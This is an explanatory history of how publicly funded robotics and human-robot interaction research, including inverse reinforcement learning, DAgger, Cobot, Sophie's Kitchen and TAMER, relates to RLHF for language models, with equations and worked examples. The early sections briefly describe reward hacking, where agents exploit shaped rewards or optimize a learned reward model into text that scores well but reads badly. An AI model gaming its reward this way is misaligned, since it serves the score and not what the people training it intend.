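# Publicly funded robotics and human-robot interaction research in the origins of AI alignment methods

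## What preference-based fine-tuning is, and what it means to trace its origins

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a trained language model using human (or AI) judgements of which of its outputs is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Before any fine-tuning, a language model only predicts how a text continues. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. After fine-tuning, it answers that the capital is Paris. RLHF also shapes tone, helpfulness and the refusal of harmful requests, which makes it one of the main practical tools of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want.

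Companies made preference-based fine-tuning famous, but many of its parts existed before companies took an interest in it. University researchers, often funded by public grants, had spent years studying how an ordinary person might teach a robot or a simulated character. How much the companies' method owes to that work is a historical question, but the answer also matters to governments, which still have to decide how much research of this kind to fund.

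### Rewards, and why they are hard to write down

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot or a program, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things are going. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, and the only actions are to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

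The rule by which the agent chooses its next action is its policy. "Heater on below 70, off otherwise" is one possible policy for the thermostat. More often a policy is a set of probabilities over actions, and in a language model it is the probabilities of the next word. A recorded run of behaviour, here a sequence of temperatures and heater settings, is a trajectory. The thermostat starts with a random policy, and the room temperature swings wildly. Over many runs the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Formally, it looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

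$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

All of this assumes we already have the reward function $r$. A thermostat's reward function fits on one line, but nobody can write one down for most things people want from a machine. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what a suitable reward would be for a household robot, or for a car in a busy city. If a designer rewards only final success, the agent gets almost no signal to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for steps that usually lead to success, but the agent may find a way to exploit each one. In one case the survey cites, agents left a game early to avoid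 later penalties. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward by doing something the designer never wanted.

Good writing is even harder to specify. No formula scores a reply to a worried student for accuracy, tact and length all at once, but a person who reads two replies can usually say which is better. Preference-based fine-tuning relies on this ability to judge quality without being able to specify it.

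### Three stages

The standard outline comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. It begins with imitation. People write good answers to sample requests, about 10,000 by Lambert's rough count, and the developers train the model to predict those answers word by word. The model learns the question-and-answer format and some basic skills.

Next the developers build a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly a person would rate a piece of behaviour. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model from the imitation stage, altered to output a single number. The developers train it on the comparisons people made. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for this step.

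In the last stage the language model answers a further batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. The usual objective includes a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model after imitation. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. If the algorithm optimizes the reward model's score hard enough, it will produce text that scores well but reads badly, which is reward hacking again, this time with a learned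 reward.

Reinforcement learning is much simpler for language models than for robots. A robot acts repeatedly, and each action changes the world in which it must act next. In the standard RLHF setup, a language model receives a prompt, produces one complete answer, and receives one score, which ends the episode. Lambert calls the implementation "very distinct from traditional RL", and any comparison with older work on robots has to account for that difference. RLHF is also now only one part of what developers do after a model's initial training, though an important one, so its history covers only part of current training. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, of a mathematical answer for instance, replaces human preference.

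### From choices to scores

The second stage has a gap in it. People supply choices, and the reward model has to produce numbers. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It turns the difference between two hidden scores into the probability that a person prefers one item to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 3 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 2, and 1/(1 + e^-2) is about 0.88, so the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 103 and 101 also give 0.88 because the formula uses only the difference, so a reward model's score is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

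To fit the reward model, developers adjust it so that the formula gives the recorded choices a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. If the person picked A in the example, the error is about 0.13. If the person picked B, it is about 2.13, and the adjustment is larger. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best account for people's choices.

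The formula is named after two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest to sensory testing of food, where no natural measuring scale exists and judges' palates tire, so it helps to give them only a few samples at a time. One example in the 1952 paper concerned roast pork from pigs on three different diets. Two judges each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred the pork from diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, while the second preferred it in seven of ten. Pooling their choices masked this disagreement, so the three diets looked much alike and the statistical test found no clear difference between them. A company that pools many raters' choices into one reward model risks hiding disagreement in the same way.

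Public money also supported closely related work. In a footnote to *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) acknowledged a contract with the US Bureau of Agricultural Economics. The footnote does not establish who funded the 1952 paper.

### The research on teaching robots, and its funders

*Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, groups the ways a person can teach a robot into four types: demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking. Three research fields developed around these kinds of signals, and all three matter to the history of RLHF.

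Learning from demonstration means teaching an agent by showing it examples of the task done well. If the agent is a robot, the teacher may steer it by remote control, move its arm by hand, or perform the task while it watches. Inverse reinforcement learning is the related problem of inferring a reward function that would explain the teacher's actions. Demonstrations are intuitive to give, but the teacher has to be able to do the task. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a learner struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

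In interactive reinforcement learning, a person gives the agent reward or guidance while it acts. This is easy for the teacher, who only has to react, but the reactions can be inconsistent. One person may reward an action that another punishes, and a distracted person may reward an action at one time and punish it at another.

Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces numerical rewards with comparisons between behaviours, so the teacher doesn't need to know how to perform the task or have a scale to grade it on. But comparisons fail when the options are all alike or all poor. Baraka and colleagues give the example of a powered exoskeleton user choosing between two uncomfortable gaits.

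Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the wider study of how people and robots communicate, teach one another and work together. It draws on design and psychology as well as engineering, and much of it has no bearing on language models. For example, the US National Science Foundation is funding a five-year centre at six universities that will place assistive robots in everyday settings (Yarbrough, 2026, *UT To Lead NSF Center That Will Study How Robots and People*).

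The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main civilian funder of basic computer science in the United States. According to Robohub, a robotics news site, the first American grant with "robot" in its title was an NSF award of $39,300 to Laurent Siklossy at the University of Texas at Austin in 1972. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds ambitious technical programmes for the Pentagon. The Office of Naval Research funds basic science, broadly defined, for the US Navy, and its contracts paid for much of Bradley's later work on paired comparisons. The European counterparts are the German Research Foundation (DFG), the French National Research Agency (ANR), and the European Union's Framework Programmes, which are multi-year research budgets for projects across several countries.

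### What "fed into" can mean

Funders often say that their grants led to modern AI. NSF's *Reinforcement Learning*, a page for the general public, credits research that the agency funded with having "helped lay the foundation" for generative AI, among other things. Such a statement can be read as at least three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the later method resembles the earlier one. This can be tested without historical research, by comparing what the person supplies in each algorithm, what the program fits to it, and how the policy then changes. But resemblance alone cannot establish descent, as the Bradley-Terry model shows. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, point out that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published the same model in 1928 to rate chess players, and that Bradley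 and Terry rediscovered it independently.

A claim of debt goes further and holds that the later authors drew on the earlier work. Citations are the obvious evidence, along with the testimony of the people involved and the movement of students and co-authors between groups. None of this evidence is fully reliable. Authors sometimes cite a paper out of courtesy, or because a reviewer asked for it, and they leave out ideas that everyone in the field has absorbed. Participants know what they had read, but they often speak years later, with credit at stake. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that the RLHF literature barely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two problems are closely related. They attribute the omission mainly to the engineering path by which a stable version of RLHF emerged. On their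 account, there is little documented debt despite the strong resemblance.

Necessity, the claim that the later method would not have appeared, or not so soon, without the earlier work, is the strongest claim and the hardest to support. It concerns counterfactual contribution, the difference a piece of work made compared with what would have happened without it, and no document can settle it. The best indirect evidence is independent discovery. If several groups reach an idea separately, no one of them was indispensable. Kaufmann and colleagues report that two groups, led by Akrour and by Cheng, introduced preference-based reinforcement learning independently in 2011, which counts against the necessity of either paper. It is much weaker evidence against the necessity of the field that produced both, because the two groups could draw on the same earlier literature and might have written neither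 paper without it. Necessity also comes in degrees, since a grant that brought a method forward by ten years made a much larger difference than one that brought it forward by six months.

A paper can draw on earlier work without having needed it. For example, an author may take a formula from one paper when three others contained the same formula. Earlier work can also be indispensable but go uncited because later authors learned it through textbooks and teachers.

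Funding acknowledgments, the statements in papers that name the grants behind them, identify who paid for the research. They cannot show that a method resembles, borrows from or depends on an older one. Researchers can use them to extend a finding about a paper to its funder, but must then also ask whether the paper would have been written without that funder's grant. A professor who lists four grants on a paper might well have written it with three.

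## The algorithms compared: learning from demonstration

The simplest way to learn from a teacher is to copy. Suppose a person drives a car while a computer records the camera image and the steering wheel's position several times a second. Each recording is one training example, with the image as the state and the wheel position as the action. A supervised learning algorithm, the kind that learns to label photographs from labelled examples, then fits a function, called the policy, that predicts the action from the state. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, class it as direct imitation, as opposed to indirect imitation, which first works out what the teacher was trying to achieve.

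In symbols, behavioural cloning looks for

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\left[\ell(s, \pi)\right]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the teacher's policy, $\ell$ is a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher in state $s$, and $d_{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of states that the teacher visits. The trouble comes from $d_{\pi^*}$. Once the learner is driving, its own actions determine what it sees next, and a small error can take it to a state the teacher never visited. It has no examples from there, so it is likely to err again and drift further off.

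*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a clone that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the teacher visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ expected mistakes over $T$ steps. Independent predictions would produce only $T\epsilon$. The bound is quadratic because the first mistake can come at any of $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ later ones. At one error in 100,000 over 1,000 steps, independent predictions would give 0.01 expected mistakes, while the compounding bound allows 10. Some problems do reach this worst case.

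The same paper shows the effect in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the learner had to steer around a track floating in space. More laps from the human expert did not reduce its falls, because the laps were much alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner often got stuck against obstacles and had no example of how to get free.

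### Asking the teacher about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The algorithm first trains a policy to imitate the teacher's demonstrations. The policy then performs the task while the computer records the states it reaches, including the bad ones. The teacher labels each state with the action they would have taken there. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection and repeats the cycle. After enough rounds, the data cover the states that the policy tends to reach.

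The resulting guarantee is

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $J$ is the total cost of following a policy for $T$ steps, and $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the states gathered over $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher could correct any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage over plain cloning disappears. The required number of rounds grows roughly with $uT$.

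On the floating track, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. An earlier method by two of the same authors still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. However, DAgger requires the teacher to remain available and to say what they would do in situations they did not create.

Newer theory has narrowed the gap between the two methods. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which developers also use to fit reward models. If the learner's class of policies includes the teacher's own, the teacher is deterministic and the policy is the same at every step, the learner's shortfall in performance relative to the teacher grows only linearly with the length of the run. Without further assumptions about the policies, questioning the teacher along the way cannot improve on that. If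 the teacher acts partly at random, as people usually do when they answer the same question twice, the quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. These results matter for language models because developers train them with the logarithmic loss.

### Inferring what the teacher wants

A cloned policy records what the teacher did without recording why. That is a poor basis for highway driving, where the traffic is different every time. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function behind the behaviour, in the hope that it will carry over to new situations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. As the derivation in Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows, when the reward depends only on the state, the condition comes down to

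$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a^*)\, V(s') \ \ge\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

for every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$. $V(s')$ is the total reward the teacher can expect from state $s'$ onwards. In words, the teacher's action $a^*$ must lead on average to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would.

Too many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes, because every action is then as good as any other, and doubling any reward that passes gives another that does. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule of thumb, preferring the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the ambiguity remains even when the optimal behaviour is known perfectly. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits Russell with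 noticing this in 1998. It shows that, for a class of problems in which the agent's choices are partly random, observing the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments helps.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do without the true reward. They assumed that it is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For a car, the features in $\phi$ might record which lane it is in and whether it has just hit something, and the unknown weights $w$ say how much the driver cares about each. The expected total reward of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where

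$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

is the policy's feature expectations, meaning how much of each feature it accumulates over time, with later moments discounted. If a learner's feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the teacher's, and the weights are no longer than 1 as a vector, then

$$\left| w \cdot \mu(\tilde{\pi}) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E) \right| \le \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \mu(\tilde{\pi}) - \mu(\pi_E) \rVert \le \epsilon$$

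and this holds whatever the weights are. A learner that spends as much time in the right-hand lane as the teacher, and collides as rarely, earns the same reward whether the teacher cared about lanes or only about collisions.

The algorithm reaches this match by alternating two steps. It first finds the weights under which the teacher outperforms every policy tried so far by the widest margin. It then runs reinforcement learning with the reward those weights define and adds the resulting policy to those already tried. It stops when no choice of weights gives the teacher an advantage of more than $\epsilon$ over all of them. The number of rounds and the number of demonstrations that suffice both grow only slightly faster than the number of features.

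One of the authors then drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced all five. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the polite style and +0.234 for the nasty one, although the theory doesn't guarantee that the weights will make sense. Abbeel and Ng could judge the match only by inspection and comparing features, because nobody had written down a true reward for any of the styles.

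RLHF follows a similar outline, in that it also fits a reward to human data and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Paul Christiano, who went on to lead the 2017 experiment on learning from human preferences, compared the earlier algorithm with his own AI control scheme in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* and called the correspondence "essentially perfect". The post is good evidence that he knew the algorithm well, but weaker evidence that his work drew on it, because it compares the algorithm with a proposal he had already made.

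Christiano also pointed out how the method could fail. Suppose a human player sometimes collects a star that the learner cannot reach. The algorithm may use stars to identify human play and so reward the learner for pursuing them. The learner could then score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways.

### From rewards to probabilities

Real teachers are inconsistent, and when no reward makes their behaviour optimal, many different mixtures of policies will match their features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them with a principle from statistical physics. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the teacher's average features, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no further preferences of its own. When actions have predictable results,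 the answer is

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{Z}$$

where $\zeta$ is a path (a trajectory), $R(\zeta)$ is its total reward, and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The new formula deals with the zero reward. A reward of zero everywhere now predicts that the teacher will take every path equally often, which is a bad prediction for a teacher who favors some paths. Doubling the reward now changes the predictions too, because it makes the teacher's expected choices more consistent. The algorithm adjusts the reward to make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. Some ambiguity remains, since adding the same amount to the reward of every path doesn't change the predictions.

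Ziebart and colleagues tried this on satellite positioning records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They treated the road network as a planning problem with over 300,000 states, one for each stretch of road, and described routes by features such as road type, speed and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best competing inverse reinforcement learning method gave 77.7%. The gain over that method was small, but in 2022 Gleave and Toyer, in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a refinement of the approach as the most popular formulation in the field.

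The formula is a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the driver has only two routes to choose from, A and B. Then $Z$ has two terms, and

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Seen this way, a demonstration is a choice among all possible paths and a comparison is a choice between two. The comparison carries less information but is much easier to compute with. The number of paths through a road network grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues needed a special algorithm to avoid listing them, whereas a sum of two terms needs no such help.

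The last stage of RLHF has the same mathematical form. With the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Ziebart's formula is the special case in which the reference model gives every answer the same probability and $\beta$ is 1. This similarity doesn't prove that the formula was borrowed, because exponential formulas of this kind are common in models of noisy choice, including Zermelo's chess ratings.

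### A game between a person and a robot

By 2016, inverse reinforcement learning looked like a possible way to give machines the right goals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell at Berkeley, argued that it had two flaws. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee each morning and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself. The fix is to have the robot maximize the person's reward. Second, standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as though no robot were watching, but someone making coffee efficiently would skip steps that help a robot learn, such as showing it where the spare supplies are.

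"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" recasts learning from demonstration as a two-player game. The person and the robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as it watches the person act. Neither player is explicitly instructed to teach or learn, but both have an incentive to do so because teaching and learning raise the shared reward.

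An example from the paper shows the difference. A person makes two items, choosing between paperclips and staples. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would conclude that the person strongly prefers staples and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they give up 0.02, and the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50. The best demonstration therefore differs from what the person would do alone, and a robot that assumes the two are the same will misjudge the person's preferences.

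In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, a robot using Ziebart's algorithm estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. Solving the full game takes a lot of computation, but Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later reduced the computation exponentially and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational.

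The standard way of training language models uses very little of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. People compare the model's answers, and developers fit a single reward model to their choices. The people are not players in a game with the model, and the model does not act on its uncertainty about what they want. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gave the field a formal statement of the alignment problem, which can shape what researchers work on even if the training code doesn't use it.

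### What reached language models

The first stage of preference-based fine-tuning has exactly the form of behavioural cloning. The state is the prompt plus the words written so far, the action is the next word, and the teacher is whoever wrote the sample answer. OpenAI's researchers have used the robotics term themselves. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to answer questions using a text-based web browser. They started with about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser, and called this first step "behavior cloning (i.e., supervised fine-tuning)". The term suited their case unusually well because each command changed the page the model would see next, much as turning the steering wheel changes a driver's view of the road.

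Most of the evidence suggests that the method came from ordinary supervised learning, despite the shared form and borrowed name. Lambert traces instruction fine-tuning, the general practice behind this first stage, to language-processing work such as T5, FLAN, T0 and Natural Instructions, which gathered many language tasks into a common format. Developers also did not need a new algorithm, because they already trained language models to predict the next word of ordinary text, and the first stage of fine-tuning applies the same objective to text that people wrote for the purpose.

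Other fields also trained systems to copy people. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, observed that machine translation copies translators and object recognition copies the people who label images, although hardly anyone in those fields called it imitation. Roboticists had taken the technique from supervised learning. Reviewing the subject in 2004, Abbeel and Ng described most existing methods as supervised learning applied to states and actions, with examples going back to a self-driving vehicle of 1989. Imitation in robotics and the first stage of language-model fine-tuning most likely both descend from supervised learning, and the fine-tuning would probably have appeared at about the same time without the robotics work.

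Robotics added an account of how copying goes wrong. It applies to text because each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Ross and colleagues had already tested DAgger on a problem of this type, reading handwritten words one letter at a time with the previous guess as a clue. They called it a "degenerate" form of imitation learning, in which the environment only returns the learner's earlier predictions. Training with the previous letter always correct gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The gain was modest, and earlier guesses had only a modest influence on each new input. In simplified experiments with language generation, Foster and colleagues found that the quality of a model trained by imitation depended little on the length of the text, though the results were less tidy than in their control tasks.

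RLHF resembles DAgger in that people respond to the learner's output and not only to a teacher's. In DAgger they have to supply the correct action, while in RLHF they only have to judge the output.

### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate

That difference became important because every method in this family needs a teacher who can do the task. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) recommended imitation for tasks such as driving, which people can demonstrate but find hard to program. Many other tasks are hard to demonstrate. The teacher may be bad at the task, or the robot's body may differ so much from a human's that no human movement corresponds to the one it should make, which roboticists call the correspondence problem. Inverse reinforcement learning reduces the difficulty because it can cope with a noisy demonstrator, but it still needs behaviour that reveals what the person wants.

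The same limit applied to language models in a milder form. Nakano and colleagues thought demonstrations alone were unlikely to take WebGPT far beyond human performance, so they also collected comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on them. When the cloned model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one, people preferred the result to a single answer from the cloned model 68% of the time and to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. A cloned model might slightly outperform its demonstrators by averaging out their errors, as Nakano and colleagues acknowledge, but cloning does not directly train it to do better than they did.

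Long before then, roboticists had begun looking for signals that a person could give without being able to perform the task. One of the first was approval or disapproval given while the agent acted, which a method called TAMER used.

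## The algorithms compared: reward given by a human trainer

Eight years before TAMER, a group at AT&T Labs let users of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world with nearly 5,000 active accounts, train a program called Cobot by rewarding and punishing it. Cobot spent most of its time chatting in a virtual living room. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot*, gave it nine actions to choose from every few minutes. It could stay silent, raise a topic, introduce two users to each other, remark on the mood of the room, or start a "roll call", a local word game in which users line up behind a phrase. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it. Hugging or spanking Cobot also counted, though these had less weight. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) explain in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* that users had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before the learning system existed.

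The learning algorithm treated these signals as ordinary reward. It credited each one to Cobot's latest action and, to some extent, to the actions before it. It also learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, because the researchers expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training and did not want them to dominate. Standard RLHF instead pools everyone's judgements into one reward model. In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every 20 actions. Of the 254 people who gave any feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer, and for most users the policy stayed close to random. One person gave feedback 594 times. That person liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for them chose roll calls 99% of the time.

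Isbell and colleagues found that Cobot's average reward fell during training because users got bored with behaviour they had once enjoyed, and because satisfied users stopped rewarding Cobot. In most reinforcement learning, a falling reward would mean that the agent was getting worse. But the two trainers the researchers examined most closely both gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had adapted strongly to their tastes.

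Cobot also fits poorly into a history that starts in publicly funded laboratories, because the 2000 version of the paper lists AT&T Labs as the address of all five authors. One of them, Peter Stone, later moved to the University of Texas at Austin and co-invented TAMER.

### What people mean by a reward

Cobot's designers had assumed that a person's reward could replace the numerical reward of ordinary reinforcement learning. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested this assumption at the MIT Media Lab in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006). Their simulated robot, Sophie, had to learn to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them, transferring the batter to a tray and putting the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and Sophie learned with a standard algorithm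 that estimates the future reward of each action in each state.

Eighteen people trained the robot. They couldn't give it orders, but at any moment they could drag a bar up or down with the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1. They could click on an object first to mark the reward as being about that object. The learning algorithm did not use the mark, which was there only to show what people were trying to communicate. Each participant earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake the robot could bake alone at the end. All but one taught it the task.

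The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many people used them to tell the robot what to do next. The clearest sign was that 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf when the robot faced it. The robot had done nothing with the object, so the reward could only have meant "pick that up". The algorithm could not interpret suggestions, so it processed the reward as approval of the current state of the kitchen.

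Participants also favored positive rewards, which made up 69.8% of the rewards each person gave on average. Most already did so in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still performing badly. Some said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people gave up on punishing the robot because it showed no immediate reaction, which may have made them think it was ignoring them.

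Sophie's participants gave more rewards per action as training progressed, apparently because they had noticed that the rewards were working, whereas Cobot's users gave less feedback over time. Sophie's participants also tended to abandon the object-specific rewards once these seemed to make no difference. They were paid volunteers with a single task to finish, while Cobot's users were chatting for fun, which could explain the contrast. In both experiments, the feedback depended on what the trainer currently thought of the learner, which a fixed reward function cannot represent. According to the MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, agents designed around these feedback habits learned faster.

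### TAMER, step by step

Knox and Stone (2008), who developed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), also thought that earlier systems had misread the trainer, but for a different reason. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward may be the delayed result of something the agent did long before, and the algorithm has to work out which action deserves the credit. Someone watching a game of Tetris can see that a bad move will cause trouble later and press the button straight away. If so, the press already includes a judgement about the move's long-term consequences, and the agent can treat it as a label on the move and learn to predict it by ordinary supervised learning.

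TAMER describes a move by how it changes a list of features. In Tetris, where the player stacks falling blocks and clears a line by filling it, the features include the height of each column and the difference in height between neighbouring columns. The model's prediction of the trainer's reward is a weighted sum of those changes,

$$\hat{H} = w \cdot \Delta f$$

where $\Delta f$ is the list of changes and $w$ the list of weights, all zero at the start. When the trainer responds with a reward $h$, the algorithm corrects the weights in proportion to its error:

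$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - \hat{H})\,\Delta f$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far one reward can move them.

Take just two features, the height of one column and the gap between it and its lower neighbour. Suppose an L-shaped piece drops into the lower column and hooks over the higher one, so that the two end up level. The first column rises by 1 and the gap shrinks by 2, which makes $\Delta f = (1, -2)$. The weights are (0, 0), so the model predicts a reward of 0. The trainer likes the move and gives +1. The error is 1, and with a step size of 0.1 the new weights are

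$$(0, 0) + 0.1 \times 1 \times (1, -2) = (0.1, -0.2)$$

The model now predicts a reward of 0.5 for the same move. It predicts −0.3 for a move that raises the column by 1 and widens the gap by 2, although the trainer has never given feedback on such a move. It also gives a small positive weight to making the column taller, which the trainer almost certainly didn't intend and later rewards have to correct.

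The agent chooses its next move by predicting the trainer's reward for each legal placement, based on the change in features it would cause, and taking the placement with the highest prediction. It chooses at random only to break ties, because the trainer makes it explore. Repeated punishment lowers the prediction for a move until an alternative ranks higher, and the agent then tries the alternative. If the trainer gives no feedback, the algorithm doesn't change the weights, since the trainer might approve of the move or might be away. Once the model is good enough, the agent can keep playing without the trainer.

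Knox and Stone wrote that TAMER "should not be seen as a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm", because it is not designed to maximize reward over time. In reinforcement learning terms, its discount factor is 0. Like Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, TAMER starts from a task with the reward function removed, but it gets the missing information from a person's evaluations of the agent's own behavior.

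A year later Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, pointed out that the agent behaves correctly as long as the model ranks the available actions in the trainer's order, even if its predictions are inaccurate. When the agent acts several times a second, too fast for a person to comment on each action, their algorithm divides each reward among the last few actions according to how long people usually take to react.

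### Fast learning, low ceiling

Nine people trained the 2008 system to play Tetris. Five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. None learned more about how the agent worked than they needed to use the buttons. By the third game, their agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent would not improve any more. Knox and Stone compared the result with published figures for programs that had learned the game without human help.

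| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Peak lines per game | Games played to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

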